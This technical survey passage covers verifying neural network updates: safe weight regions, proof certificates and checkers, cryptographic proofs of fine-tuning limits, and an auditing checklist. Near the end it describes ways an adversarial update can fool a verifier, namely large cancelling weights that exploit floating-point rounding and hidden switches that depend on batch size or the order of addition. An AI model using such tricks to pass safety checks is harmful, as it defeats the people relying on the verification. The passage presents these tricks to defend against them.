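*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes an exact way to compare the two versions. The method divides the input set into pieces on which both networks are linear, then compares their formulas on each piece. It can also construct the region where the versions differ by more than a chosen amount. For the harmless update and a limit of 0.15, that region is where x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.75. An engineer can use this region to see where to look, but a large network can have far too many pieces to list.

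Two tools from 2026 apply the same ideas to one network with two similar inputs, to prove that a small change in the input can't change the output much. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents TwoSafe, which is built on VeryDiff's code. It handles networks with up to 500 neurons in a layer or six layers of 50, while the previous method reached 15 neurons. The team checked their core theorems in Isabelle, which guards against errors in the mathematics but not against bugs in the program.

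*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, which splits cases on whether the difference between paired neurons is positive or negative. On ACAS Xu it solved 67 problems, while two variants that split on individual neurons solved 12 and 9. On CIFAR-10 it solved 23, fewer than either variant. The same kind of split could help when comparing two versions of a network, but Fukuda and colleagues didn't test that.

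### When closeness is the wrong test

A new version that stays close to a faulty network can keep its faults. Suppose the network in service is the small network after the harmful update, whose output reaches 1.6. Any new version that stays within 0.05 of it must reach at least 1.55, so proving closeness also proves that the new version breaks the rule. A faithful compressed copy of an ACAS Xu network that violates property 2 will also violate it, unless the original network's score for "clear of conflict" exceeds the next highest score by less than twice the permitted difference.

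An update that is meant to change behaviour can fail the test because it changes the output. Lowering the harmful weight from 1.6 to 1.4 repairs the network, but it moves the output by 0.2 at (1,0), so the repair would fail with a limit of 0.1. A limit of 0.25 would allow the repair, but it would also allow an update that raises the weight to 1.8 and makes the fault worse. For a repair, the engineer therefore has to verify the rule itself on the new weights.

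## Finding in advance which weight changes are safe

All the methods so far start after an update has been made. In the fourth method, the engineer first certifies a region of safe weights, once, and then forces every later update to stay inside it.

### A safe region for the small network

Suppose both output weights of the small network can vary by up to r around their original value of 1. The two-case argument still applies, so y never exceeds the larger output weight, which is at most 1 + r. The rule y < 1.5 therefore holds for all these weights whenever r is below 0.5. With r = 0.49, the proof covers every pair of weights between 0.51 and 1.49, which includes the harmless update (1.2 and 1.1) but not the harmful one (1.6 and 1).

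Plain intervals can't certify any region here, because their bound on y is 2(1 + r), which is too high even when r is 0. Cutting the input square into quarters solves the problem, because the interval bound is then 1 + r in every quarter.

The region also excludes some safe updates, such as setting both output weights to −100.

The region shrinks if the hidden weights can change too. At the input (1,0), h1 can then reach 1 + r and y can reach (1 + r)², so r has to stay below about 0.22. The engineer can allow larger changes to only the two output weights or smaller changes to all six weights, and the better choice depends on which weights future updates will need to change.

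### What a region guarantees

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set T of weight values that contains the current weights and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, c)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here x is an input, c is its correct label, and E is the average over the inputs the network will receive. The function φ measures how badly the network does on one input. In the experiments, φ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, so δ = 0.1 means every network in the region is at least 90% accurate.

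This guarantee holds for every weight setting in the region, but only for the average over inputs, not for each input. The same approach could certify a rule over an input region, but the bounds would be looser because they would have to cover all the inputs and weights at once.

A valid region exists only if the current network already meets the limit. The current weights alone then form a valid region, but it allows no updates, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest region they can find. To make the problem manageable, they consider only boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper bound, and replace the true average with an average over a sample of examples.

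### Bounding every network in the box

For each example, the method fixes the input and lets the weights vary. Suppose a weight lies within r of w, and the value it multiplies lies within s of v. Their product then lies within

|w|s + r|v| + rs

of wv. The method adds these ranges over a neuron's incoming connections and applies the activation function to both ends of the result. This works for any activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU.

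If every weight in the small network can change by up to 0.1, then at the input (1,0) the first neuron's sum is between 0.9 and 1.1, so h1 is too, and h2 is 0. Multiplying h1 by an output weight between 0.9 and 1.1 gives a range of 1 ± 0.21 for y. The upper limit of 1.21 is exact, while the lower limit of 0.79 is slightly loose because the true minimum is 0.81.

For a classifier, the method compares the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for each other label. If the correct label's score is higher in every comparison, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. Otherwise, the method counts the example as wrong. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

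The count is pessimistic because one setting of the weights may get the first example wrong and another setting the second, even if no single setting gets both wrong. The ranges also widen from layer to layer, so in deep networks the weights in the early layers may have almost no room to change.

### Searching for a large box

The search adjusts the limits on all the weights by gradient steps. It tries to increase

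size of the box + λ × (δ − average worst-case error)

where λ is a penalty that is never negative. While the box satisfies the limit δ, λ falls towards zero and the box grows. When the box breaks the limit, λ rises until the box shrinks again. Accuracy changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The search therefore uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

Gradient steps can end slightly past the limit. On the small network, a search might stop at r = 0.503, which is not safe. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore recalculate the worst-case accuracy for the finished box, this time using true accuracy. A reviewer needs to check only this final certificate, not how the search found the box.

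The largest box isn't necessarily the most useful. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room to learn the next task came early. The search seems to widen the limits on weights that hardly affect the output, while leaving the influential ones almost no room to change. The program therefore saves boxes at regular intervals and certifies each one.

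Knowing something about the next update can also help. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a network learned one pair of digits, then reached only 20% accuracy on a second pair when its weights had to stay inside the safe region. Using a small sample of the second task to choose which 17.5% of the weights could move raised this to 73%, although results varied widely between runs. The certificate for the first pair stays valid because the sample affects only which safe region is chosen.

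### Keeping updates inside

To keep the weights inside the region, the training program clamps each one, replacing any value outside its interval with the nearest limit. On the small network with r = 0.49, clamping reduces the harmful update's weight from 1.6 to 1.49, so y stays below 1.5. This works for any training method and any data, including maliciously chosen data.

Clamping the weights to the safe region once, at the end of training, keeps the update safe but may undo what the network has learned. If they are clamped after every training step instead, the other weights can adjust. The guarantee holds for any number of updates within the region, because the region stays fixed around the old network.

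If the network learns several tasks in turn, each task needs its own region, and the weights have to stay where all the regions overlap. Suppose the first task allows a weight between 0.51 and 1.49, and training moves it to 1.4. If the second task allows 1.2 to 1.6, later updates have to keep the weight between 1.2 and 1.49. The overlap always contains the current weights, but it can become too narrow for the network to learn anything new. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can then compute a new region around the current weights, if they have kept examples from the earlier tasks.

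The final check should use the weights in the deployed file, because rounding can move a weight outside the safe region. For example, rounding 1.49 to one decimal place gives 1.5, which breaks the rule.

### Results on digits, photographs and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs that a network learns one after another. The network had two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and training could change all of them. When the network was told which pair each image came from, every method learned the new digits without forgetting the old ones. When it had to choose among all the digits it had seen, every method became less accurate as the number of tasks grew. Training within the safe regions gave accuracy comparable to the other methods and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. Training on two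 tasks this way took 43 seconds on average, including 13 seconds to find the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

The experiment on Split-CIFAR10, a similar division of ten kinds of photograph, was much more limited. It used ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and only the final linear layer could change after the first task, although the paper's appendix describes the trainable part as a small multi-layer network. Accuracy was again comparable to that of other methods. It was consistently higher when the task was always to tell animals from vehicles, but the guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved.

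The language experiments also changed only a final linear layer. Fixed models from OpenAI, Voyage and other companies turned each text into a list of numbers, which the linear layer used to classify the text. The layer first learned to detect hate speech in one dataset, then trained on five others while its weights stayed inside a region that guaranteed a minimum accuracy on the first dataset. In a second experiment, it trained on English reviews and then on reviews in other languages. The guarantees were high enough to be useful, and the restricted updates usually lost little accuracy on the new data.

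A single linear layer is the easiest case for this method. Each label's score has its own weights, so the worst case for each example can be computed exactly. These experiments therefore don't show that the method can certify a useful region for fine-tuning a whole language model. If a company replaces the model that produces the linear layer's inputs, the certificate no longer applies, even if the layer itself hasn't changed.

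### Whether the guarantee covers new examples

The final certificate is a proof about the sampled examples. To extend it to new inputs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract a correction for sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the correction for N independent examples is

√( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

where β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, this is 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points. A certified accuracy of 92% on the sample then becomes 90.5% on new inputs from the same source. With only 200 examples, the number that the method draws from each earlier task when it recomputes a region, the correction would be 10.7 points.

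The formula assumes that the examples were not used to choose what is being tested. A network that simply memorised 10,000 examples would score 100% on them, and the formula would wrongly put its score on new ones at 98.5% or higher. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the examples should be kept out of training, but their published algorithm trains the network and computes the region on the same dataset.

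Keeping the examples out of training isn't enough if the search for the region still uses them. Suppose a hate-speech classifier has one weight for each word, and 5,000 rare words each appear in one message in 100,000, always a harmless one. A sample of 10,000 messages will miss about 4,500 of these words. The search can widen the limits on the missed words' weights indefinitely, because none of the sampled messages contains them. The region then includes networks that label every message containing one of those words as hateful. Such messages make up about 4.5% of the total, so accuracy could fall by three times the correction.

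A fresh sample repairs this:

1. Fix the region so that nobody can change it.
2. Draw new examples that played no part in training or in the search.
3. Score each example 1 if the bounds allow any network in the region to get it wrong, and 0 otherwise.
4. Average the scores and add the correction.

Once the region is fixed, the scores are independent numbers between 0 and 1, so the formula applies. The result covers every network in the region at once, because no network's average error can exceed the average of the worst cases. It holds even if somebody designs an update after seeing the fresh sample. In the hate-speech example, about 450 of the 10,000 fresh messages would contain a word that the first sample missed, and those messages would count as errors.

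Testing only the updated network on fresh examples would also be valid, but the result wouldn't apply to the next update. If an engineer certifies ten saved boxes on the same fresh sample and then chooses among them, the correction rises from 1.5 to 1.9 points. A fresh sample doesn't help if the inputs change, for example because people start using new insults.

### Checking every case instead of a sample

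When the number of possible inputs is small, the program can check them all and needs no correction. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which action to take. The method lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe, then finds a region of weights for which the network's preferred action is safe in all of them. Because the action must be safe for every input, good results on some inputs can't make up for a failure on another.

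The search needs a smooth condition, so it uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one, a total above 75% ensures that the most likely action is safe, because at least one safe action must then have a probability above 25% and the unsafe one has less than 25%.

One test used Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a four-by-four grid without falling into holes. The network learned one map and then trained on another. Anisimov and colleagues then measured how safe it still was on the first map, over ten runs:

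| Method | Dangerous states handled safely | Safe journeys on the old map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% |
| Retraining that penalises changes to important weights | 94% | 60% |
| Retraining inside the region | 100% | 100% |

All three methods mastered the new map. On eight-by-eight grids, staying inside the region slightly reduced performance on the new map. The guarantee covers only the old map, so it doesn't stop the agent from falling into a hole on the new one. The method also requires a finite list of states and an agent that always takes its preferred action, so it doesn't directly apply to a controller that reads continuous measurements.

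### Two earlier methods

InterContiNet, which Wolczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) presented in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, also keeps each weight inside an interval. It starts with wide intervals and shrinks them until the network is accurate enough for any weights within them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that this finds a valid region without trying to find the largest, and that the intervals can shrink to almost nothing. In their timing test, InterContiNet took 52 seconds to find its region, four times as long as their own method. Wolczyk and colleagues also could not make batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, work with intervals, so they avoided it.

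*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) restores proofs after an update instead of certifying a region of weights beforehand. The method stores an interval for every neuron from the old proof. During retraining, it adds examples drawn from the inputs the proof covers and penalises neuron values outside the stored intervals. It then checks whether the old proof still holds. If not, it tries to prove the property again, and if that fails, it adjusts the biases of the neurons whose values fall outside their intervals.

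Adjusting a bias can change the network more than necessary. Suppose the method repairs the harmful update by lowering the output's bias. If it treats h1 and h2 as separate intervals, it computes an upper bound of 2.6 for 1.6 h1 + h2, so it has to subtract 1.11 to bring the bound down to 1.49. The true maximum is 1.6, so subtracting 0.11 would have been enough.

Pham and Sun tested 42 networks that satisfied ACAS Xu property 3. Ordinary retraining preserved the property in 37 of them, and their method preserved it in all 42. For classifiers of digits and photographs, the method preserved all 50 robustness properties, while ordinary retraining preserved none. Most of the benefit came from the method's extra training examples, which alone preserved all 50. Only one network, an ACAS Xu one, needed its biases adjusted, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%.

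These proofs don't protect accuracy outside the input regions they cover. In one test, a network learned five pairs of digits in turn. At the end, all 25 robustness proofs from the first pair still held, but the network's accuracy on the digits 2 to 7 had fallen to zero.

### Proving how an update changed the weights

A company may want to prove that it followed the agreed limits without revealing its weights. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, designed cryptographic proofs for this. The company first publishes a commitment to the old weights and another to the new ones. A commitment is a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The company then proves one of three facts about the difference between the two versions:

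- **Norm:** the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, is below a limit.
- **Rank:** the change to a table of weights is a sum of at most r simple patterns, each formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning language models, makes changes of this kind.
- **Sparsity:** at most k weights have changed.

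The rank and sparsity proofs rely on random checks that a false claim is extremely unlikely to pass. For rank, the company represents the weight change as a polynomial, a formula built from powers of two variables, and claims that this polynomial equals a sum of r simpler products. The auditor compares the two formulas at a random point. If the formulas differ, they agree at so few points that the chance of missing the difference is below 1 in 2²⁴³.

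Shang and colleagues tested a prototype on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The combined proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full list of weight changes.

The norm proof has a serious error and is unreliable until it is fixed. The auditor multiplies the list of weight changes by random lists of +1s and −1s, adds up each result and accepts the update if every total is below a threshold. With the reported settings, the threshold is 4.4 times the permitted size ε. An update that changes a single weight by 4ε always gives a total of 4ε or −4ε, so it always passes. Under the published theorem, such a large change should almost always fail. The theorem's proof wrongly treats a limit on the chance of large totals as a limit on the chance of small ones.

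Even a correct proof of this kind would not show that the new version is safe. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their method constrains how the weights change, not how the model behaves. The small network shows why, starting from output weights of 1 and 1:

| New output weights | Weights changed | Rank of change | Size of change | Rule y < 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.22 | holds |
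| 1.6 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | fails |
| −100 and −100 | 2 | 1 | 143 | holds |

A limit of one changed weight would accept only the harmful update. A rank limit of 1 would accept all three.

A safe region could connect a limit on the norm of a weight change to the network's behaviour. In the small network, a change with a norm below 0.49 moves each output weight by less than 0.49, so it stays inside the safe region. A sound proof of that norm limit would therefore also prove the safety rule. In a large network, however, the norm limit couldn't exceed the smallest distance from any weight to the edge of its interval, which could rule out almost every useful update. Rank limits don't help, because a change of rank 1 can be any size.

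Proving directly that each weight lies inside its interval would be more useful. The time needed for a general-purpose cryptographic proof grows with the number of weights. Shang and colleagues estimate that proving a norm limit this way would take about 11 hours for one table of 17 million weights. A final linear layer with a few thousand weights would take far less time. The company could reuse the old commitments for the frozen layers to show that they hadn't changed, and prove the interval limits only for the final layer. Shang and colleagues did not build this combination.

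### Pre-planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers to plan some updates to machine-learning medical devices in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the device together with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles for these plans in 2023.

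Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present safe regions as a way to meet these rules, which they say require manufacturers to show beforehand that updates are safe. In practice, the plans require less. A plan can set acceptance tests for the manufacturer to run on each new version, and it doesn't have to include a mathematical proof.

A safe region could make a manufacturer's plan for updating a network more precise. Suppose a network that reads scans needs regular adjustment as hospitals buy new scanners. The plan could state an interval for each weight in the final layer, with a certificate that accuracy on scans from the existing machines stays above 90% as long as every weight stays within its interval. The manufacturer would still have to test each update on scans from the new machines, because the certificate doesn't cover them.

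The manufacturer should also certify a minimum accuracy for each important group of patients. If a rare disease accounts for 5% of scans, a network could miss every case of it and still be 95% accurate overall. A separate minimum for those scans would prevent this, but the fresh sample would have to include enough of them. With only 500 such scans, the correction at 99% confidence is 6.8 percentage points, so the network would have to get nearly 97% of them right in the worst case to guarantee 90% accuracy.

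## Checking the verifier's answer

All four routes end with a program reporting that the rule holds. Running the network once can confirm a counterexample, but it can't confirm this report. Test problems with planted counterexamples catch some false proofs. Every question in the 2025 competition's version of SoundnessBench had one, so Kaulen and colleagues could treat any "proved" answer as a likely bug. This check doesn't work on a real update, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

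Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, describes a mature verifier as a complex library that runs on several platforms, and considers proving it correct close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can produce a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a separate program can check. This helps only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and there are strong reasons to believe its code is correct. The checker will then reject any false proof caused by a bug in the verifier.

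### A certificate for the small network

Take the original small network in the case where x1 is at least x2, so that y = x1 − x2. A violation would have to satisfy all four of these lines:

x1 ≤ 1
−x2 ≤ 0
−y ≤ −1.5
y − x1 + x2 ≤ 0

The first two lines are input limits, the third is the negated rule, and the last is half of the equation for y. Adding the four lines cancels everything on the left and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no input in this case can break the rule.

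The certificate is the list of multipliers used in the sum, here 1, 1, 1 and 1. A checker multiplies each line by its multiplier, adds the results and checks whether the total is a contradiction. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers.

After the harmless update, the last line becomes y − 1.2 x1 + 1.2 x2 ≤ 0. The old multipliers no longer cancel the left side, so the checker rejects them. The multipliers 1.2, 1.2, 1 and 1 work because they give the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.3. For the harmful update, no multipliers work, because the input (1,0) satisfies all four lines.

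### Farkas's lemma and the proof tree

The same method works for any set of linear inequalities. Write them as Av ≤ b, where v lists the unknowns. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, defines a certificate as a list of fractions λ that satisfies

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0, λᵀb < 0

The multipliers can't be negative, because a negative number would reverse an inequality. Once the inequalities are multiplied and added together, the left sides have to cancel and the right sides have to total less than zero. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, even if finding them takes a sophisticated solver.

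A ReLU network is not linear, so one list of multipliers is rarely enough. The certificate for a whole network is a tree of case splits, like the ones that IVAN reuses, with a separate list for each leaf. The checker must confirm that every split covers both states of the neuron and that every leaf ends in a contradiction. The tree for the small network has two leaves, and the leaf for x2 ≥ x1 has the same certificate as the other leaf, with x1 and x2 exchanged. If a bug dropped that leaf, the remaining arithmetic would still be correct, but it would cover only half of the input square.

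### Marabou's proofs and their checkers

Marabou has been able to produce such trees since 2022. Its lists are shorter, with one number per equation, and the checker works out the multipliers for the variables' limits. In the small network, the number −1 for the equation proves the case x1 ≥ x2 for the original weights and the harmless update, but not for the harmful one. An engineer can therefore try an old certificate on new weights with little computation, provided the checker uses the new equations and limits.

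Marabou's proofs also contain lemmas, which are tighter limits that Marabou derives along the way. In the small network, for example, z2 = x2 − x1 is at most 1, so h2 is also at most 1. Each lemma must have its own list of numbers and follow one of eight permitted patterns.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could affect its verdict. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rebuilt the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. They proved the part of Farkas's lemma that the checker relies on, and also that a split into "on" and "off" misses no case and that the lemma patterns are valid. They left for later the theorem that combines these results, which would state that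 no violation exists whenever the checker accepts a tree.

Exact checking is slow. On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, the original checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Both accepted every proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to their choice of data structures, which made the checker easier to verify, so a faster version may be possible.

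The Imandra checker starts from the equations and limits that Marabou built, not from the ONNX file. If Marabou misread the file, the checker could accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

### Making proofs smaller

Marabou saves every lemma it derives, including many that the final contradictions never use. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, work backwards from each leaf to find the lemmas it depends on and delete the rest. They then look for lemmas that a contradiction uses but doesn't need. If a sum is −0.5 and a lemma accounts for only 0.2 of that, the sum without the lemma is still negative, at −0.3, so the lemma can be removed.

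The table gives averages over the queries that every version of the method solved. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers.

| Networks | Original size | Reduced size | Original checking time | Reduced checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Digit classifier (from CORA) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
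| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |

The digit classifier's proofs are among the smaller ones but take longest to check, probably because the network's 1,750 neurons make each list much longer. Shrinking the proofs made verification up to 24% slower. All these checking times are for Marabou's original checker. If the Imandra checker were again 2,000 times slower, it would need more than four hours to check a reduced ACAS Xu proof.

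Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more often. With 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours per query, the original version proved 82 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on 57. Deleting unused lemmas eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of proofs to 107, but 29 queries still timed out. An engineer who needs a certificate may therefore have to use a smaller network or a narrower rule.

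*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving the rule on a smaller, simplified network instead. One part of the certificate proves that the simplified network obeys the rule, and the other proves that its possible outputs include all those of the original network. The tool CORA simplifies a network by removing neurons with similar ranges and adding an interval that covers their effect.

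On the quarter of the small network's input square where both inputs are at most 0.5, h2 lies between 0 and 0.5. Replacing h2 with that interval leaves one neuron and gives y ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which proves the rule there. On the whole square, the interval is 0 to 1 and the bound is 2, which is too weak to prove the rule, so the method would have to restore the neuron. After an update, both parts of the certificate need checking against the new weights. Elboher and colleagues have described the method but not yet tested it, so nobody knows how much smaller the proofs would be.

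### One definition for running and verifying

A certificate is no help if the verifier and the deployed system use different networks. A network trained with the PyTorch library usually passes through an exporter, an ONNX file and the verifier's own format, and any of these conversions can change it. Some exporters run the program once and record the operations it performs. Suppose a program multiplies h1 by 1.2 when x1 is below 0.9 and by 1.6 otherwise. If the exporter runs it on the input (0.5, 0.5), the ONNX file contains only the multiplication by 1.2, and the verifier proves the rule for a different network from the one that will be deployed.

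Other errors leave the file looking normal. George and colleagues describe a program that should add a bias to each column of a table of scores but adds it to each row instead. If the table is square, the program runs without an error message and produces plausible numbers.

The TorchLean system avoids part of this problem by defining the network once, in Lean, as a graph of operations with precise mathematical meanings. Training, execution and verification all use that graph. Lean can interpret it with exact real numbers, intervals or 32-bit floating-point numbers. Table sizes are part of the definition, so Lean rejects many size mismatches before the program runs.

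TorchLean checks certificates based on bound propagation. An outside tool such as α-CROWN supplies bounds for each neuron, along with the straight lines that enclose each ReLU and the slopes it chose for those lines. The certificate can also state which neurons are on or off in a particular case. Lean repeats each step on its own graph and accepts the certificate only if the bounds agree.

On 30 questions about handwritten digits, TorchLean's own linear bounds proved six, while the outside tool reported 13 as proved. Those 13 count as TorchLean results only after Lean checks their certificates. Lean also lacks the full α,β-CROWN search, including branch and bound, which George and colleagues are still developing.

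Even the six proofs depend on more than Lean's small kernel. The experiment used the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, whose results the kernel can't check. TorchLean has an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but one stage of training a controller took 1,212 seconds with that model, compared with about 0.015 seconds in Python. The GPU code that TorchLean can use to run networks faster is also outside the proof. George and colleagues record the assumption that this code agrees with the Lean definitions. Users can test that assumption, but it has not been proved.

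### Proving part of a verifier correct

A certificate covers only one answer, while a proof about the verifier itself would cover every answer. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for part of VERAPAK, a verifier that cuts the input set into smaller boxes and passes each one to another verifier. If VERAPAK lost a box, it could report that a rule holds for the whole input set without having checked all of it.

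Davis and colleagues modelled the cutting procedure in Dafny, a programming language with an automated prover. They proved that the procedure divides the input set correctly and that the program always stops, even if the other verifier returns "unknown" every time. The program may still exhaust its budget and stop without an answer. The proof assumes that the other verifier is sound, so the program would accept a false "proved" from it.

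The Dafny model uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK is a Python program that rounds, which can leave gaps. If the range from 0 to 1 is cut into three equal pieces using only three decimal places, each piece has width 0.333, so the pieces end at 0.333, 0.666 and 0.999, and nothing covers the last thousandth. Davis and colleagues look for discrepancies like this by running the Python code on many automatically generated boxes and testing whether the results meet the conditions they proved in Dafny. These tests increase confidence in the program, but they don't prove that it always meets those conditions.

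### When a correct proof fails on the deployed network

Rounding can also make a network break the rule even when its certificate is correct. Suppose an update adds 20,000,000 to the output of the harmless version and then subtracts it. In exact arithmetic nothing changes, so y is still at most 1.2 and the certificate is valid. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size can only be even whole numbers. At (1,0) the computer rounds 20,000,001.2 to 20,000,002, and after the subtraction y is 2, which breaks the rule.

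Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, did much the same to a digit classifier. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. A formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the deployed network labelled differently. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

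Murray found no such failures in the three unaltered networks at the usual distances. False certificates existed only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter in practice. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for these networks, but a serious one when an update comes from someone who might want to deceive the verifier.

The order of additions matters too. Evaluated from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used sums like these as hidden switches in a digit classifier. With PyTorch on a GPU, one version was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed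 one.

In tests of eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, which is part of α,β-CROWN, none reliably detected the switch that responds to 32-bit or 64-bit precision, or the hardest of the three switches that respond to the order of addition. That last switch never activated in the tested environments, although it could in others. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it then describes the ideal network more accurately while the deployed network still rounds.

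One remedy is to require a larger margin. An exact certifier like the one Murray tested accepts an image if no input change within the certified distance could close the gap between the top score and any other score. Murray's method also calculates how far rounding could move the scores for inputs within that distance, and requires the gap to be large enough to cover both effects. The same idea would reject the small network's update with the 20,000,000, because its margin is only 0.3 and rounding can move y by up to 1.

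The method rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it takes milliseconds per image. It also rejected few correct certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment allowed it to accept most of the correct certificates it had rejected. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. The theory covers networks without convolutions and with activations, such as ReLU, that add no rounding error.

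Szász and colleagues suggest making the deployment environment always perform the same operations in the same order, then verifying exactly that computation. They did not build a verifier that does this, and the restriction may rule out some GPU libraries. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and so makes rounding errors easier to bound.

### A checklist for auditing a verified update

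An auditor should make these checks in order, because a later one means little if an earlier one fails.

1. **Is it the same file?** Compare a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the file that the verifier read with a hash of the file on the deployed system. Vehicle can do this automatically. If the system converts the file again before running it, compare the two networks' outputs on many recorded inputs, including some near the limits of the rule. Record this agreement as tested, not proved.

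2. **Is the preprocessing the same?** Retraining often changes how software scales its inputs. Suppose the old software divided distances by 10,000 feet, so that 0.15 to 0.18 in the rule file meant 1,500 to 1,800 feet. If the new software divides by 12,000, the same numbers mean 1,800 to 2,160 feet, and the proof covers almost none of the intended range. Convert the limits back into physical units using the new software, and check the scaling of the outputs as well.

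3. **Is the number format the same?** Find out whether the verifier reasoned about real numbers or about the format that the deployed system uses. If it used real numbers, ask for a bound on the rounding error and confirm that the proven margin is larger. The bound has to hold for the deployed hardware, library and batch size. If the update came from an outside supplier, look for very large weights or biases that cancel each other, though a careful attacker may hide them.

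4. **Is the specification the same?** Compare the rule file line by line with the one used for the previous version. Somebody may have narrowed the input limits after a timeout in order to get a proof. Any difference needs approval from the people responsible for the system's safety.

5. **Has an independent program checked the certificate?** Run the checker again instead of relying on a log, and note whether it uses exact arithmetic. Confirm that its equations match the weights in the deployed file. Then delete one leaf from a copy of the certificate and make sure that the checker rejects it. If the verifier can't produce certificates, repeat the proof with a second verifier that uses a different method, and record that the result still depends on both programs' code.

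## Extending the proof to the whole system

A verified update satisfies a rule about the network's outputs, but whether a self-driving car stays on the road also depends on the wind, the sensors and how each steering decision affects the next. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, notes that tools which check a network in isolation cannot establish that the system it controls stays safe over time.

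### A sensible rule that lets the car leave the road

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, study a car on a straight road, 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind. At each time step a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line. A neural network reads the current and previous measurements and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity:

new wind = wind + shift
new position = position + velocity + new wind
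new reading = new position + sensor error
new velocity = velocity + network(new reading, previous reading)

The shift is at most 1 in either direction and the sensor error at most 0.25. The car has to stay within 3 metres of the centre, however long it drives.

An obvious rule is that the network must always steer back towards the centre. A network that outputs minus the current reading obeys this rule, and a verifier could prove that it does. The table compares this network with one that outputs the previous reading minus twice the current reading. Both cars start at rest in the centre and have perfect sensors.

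| Step | Wind shift | Position, minus current reading | Position, previous minus twice current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −4 | −1 |

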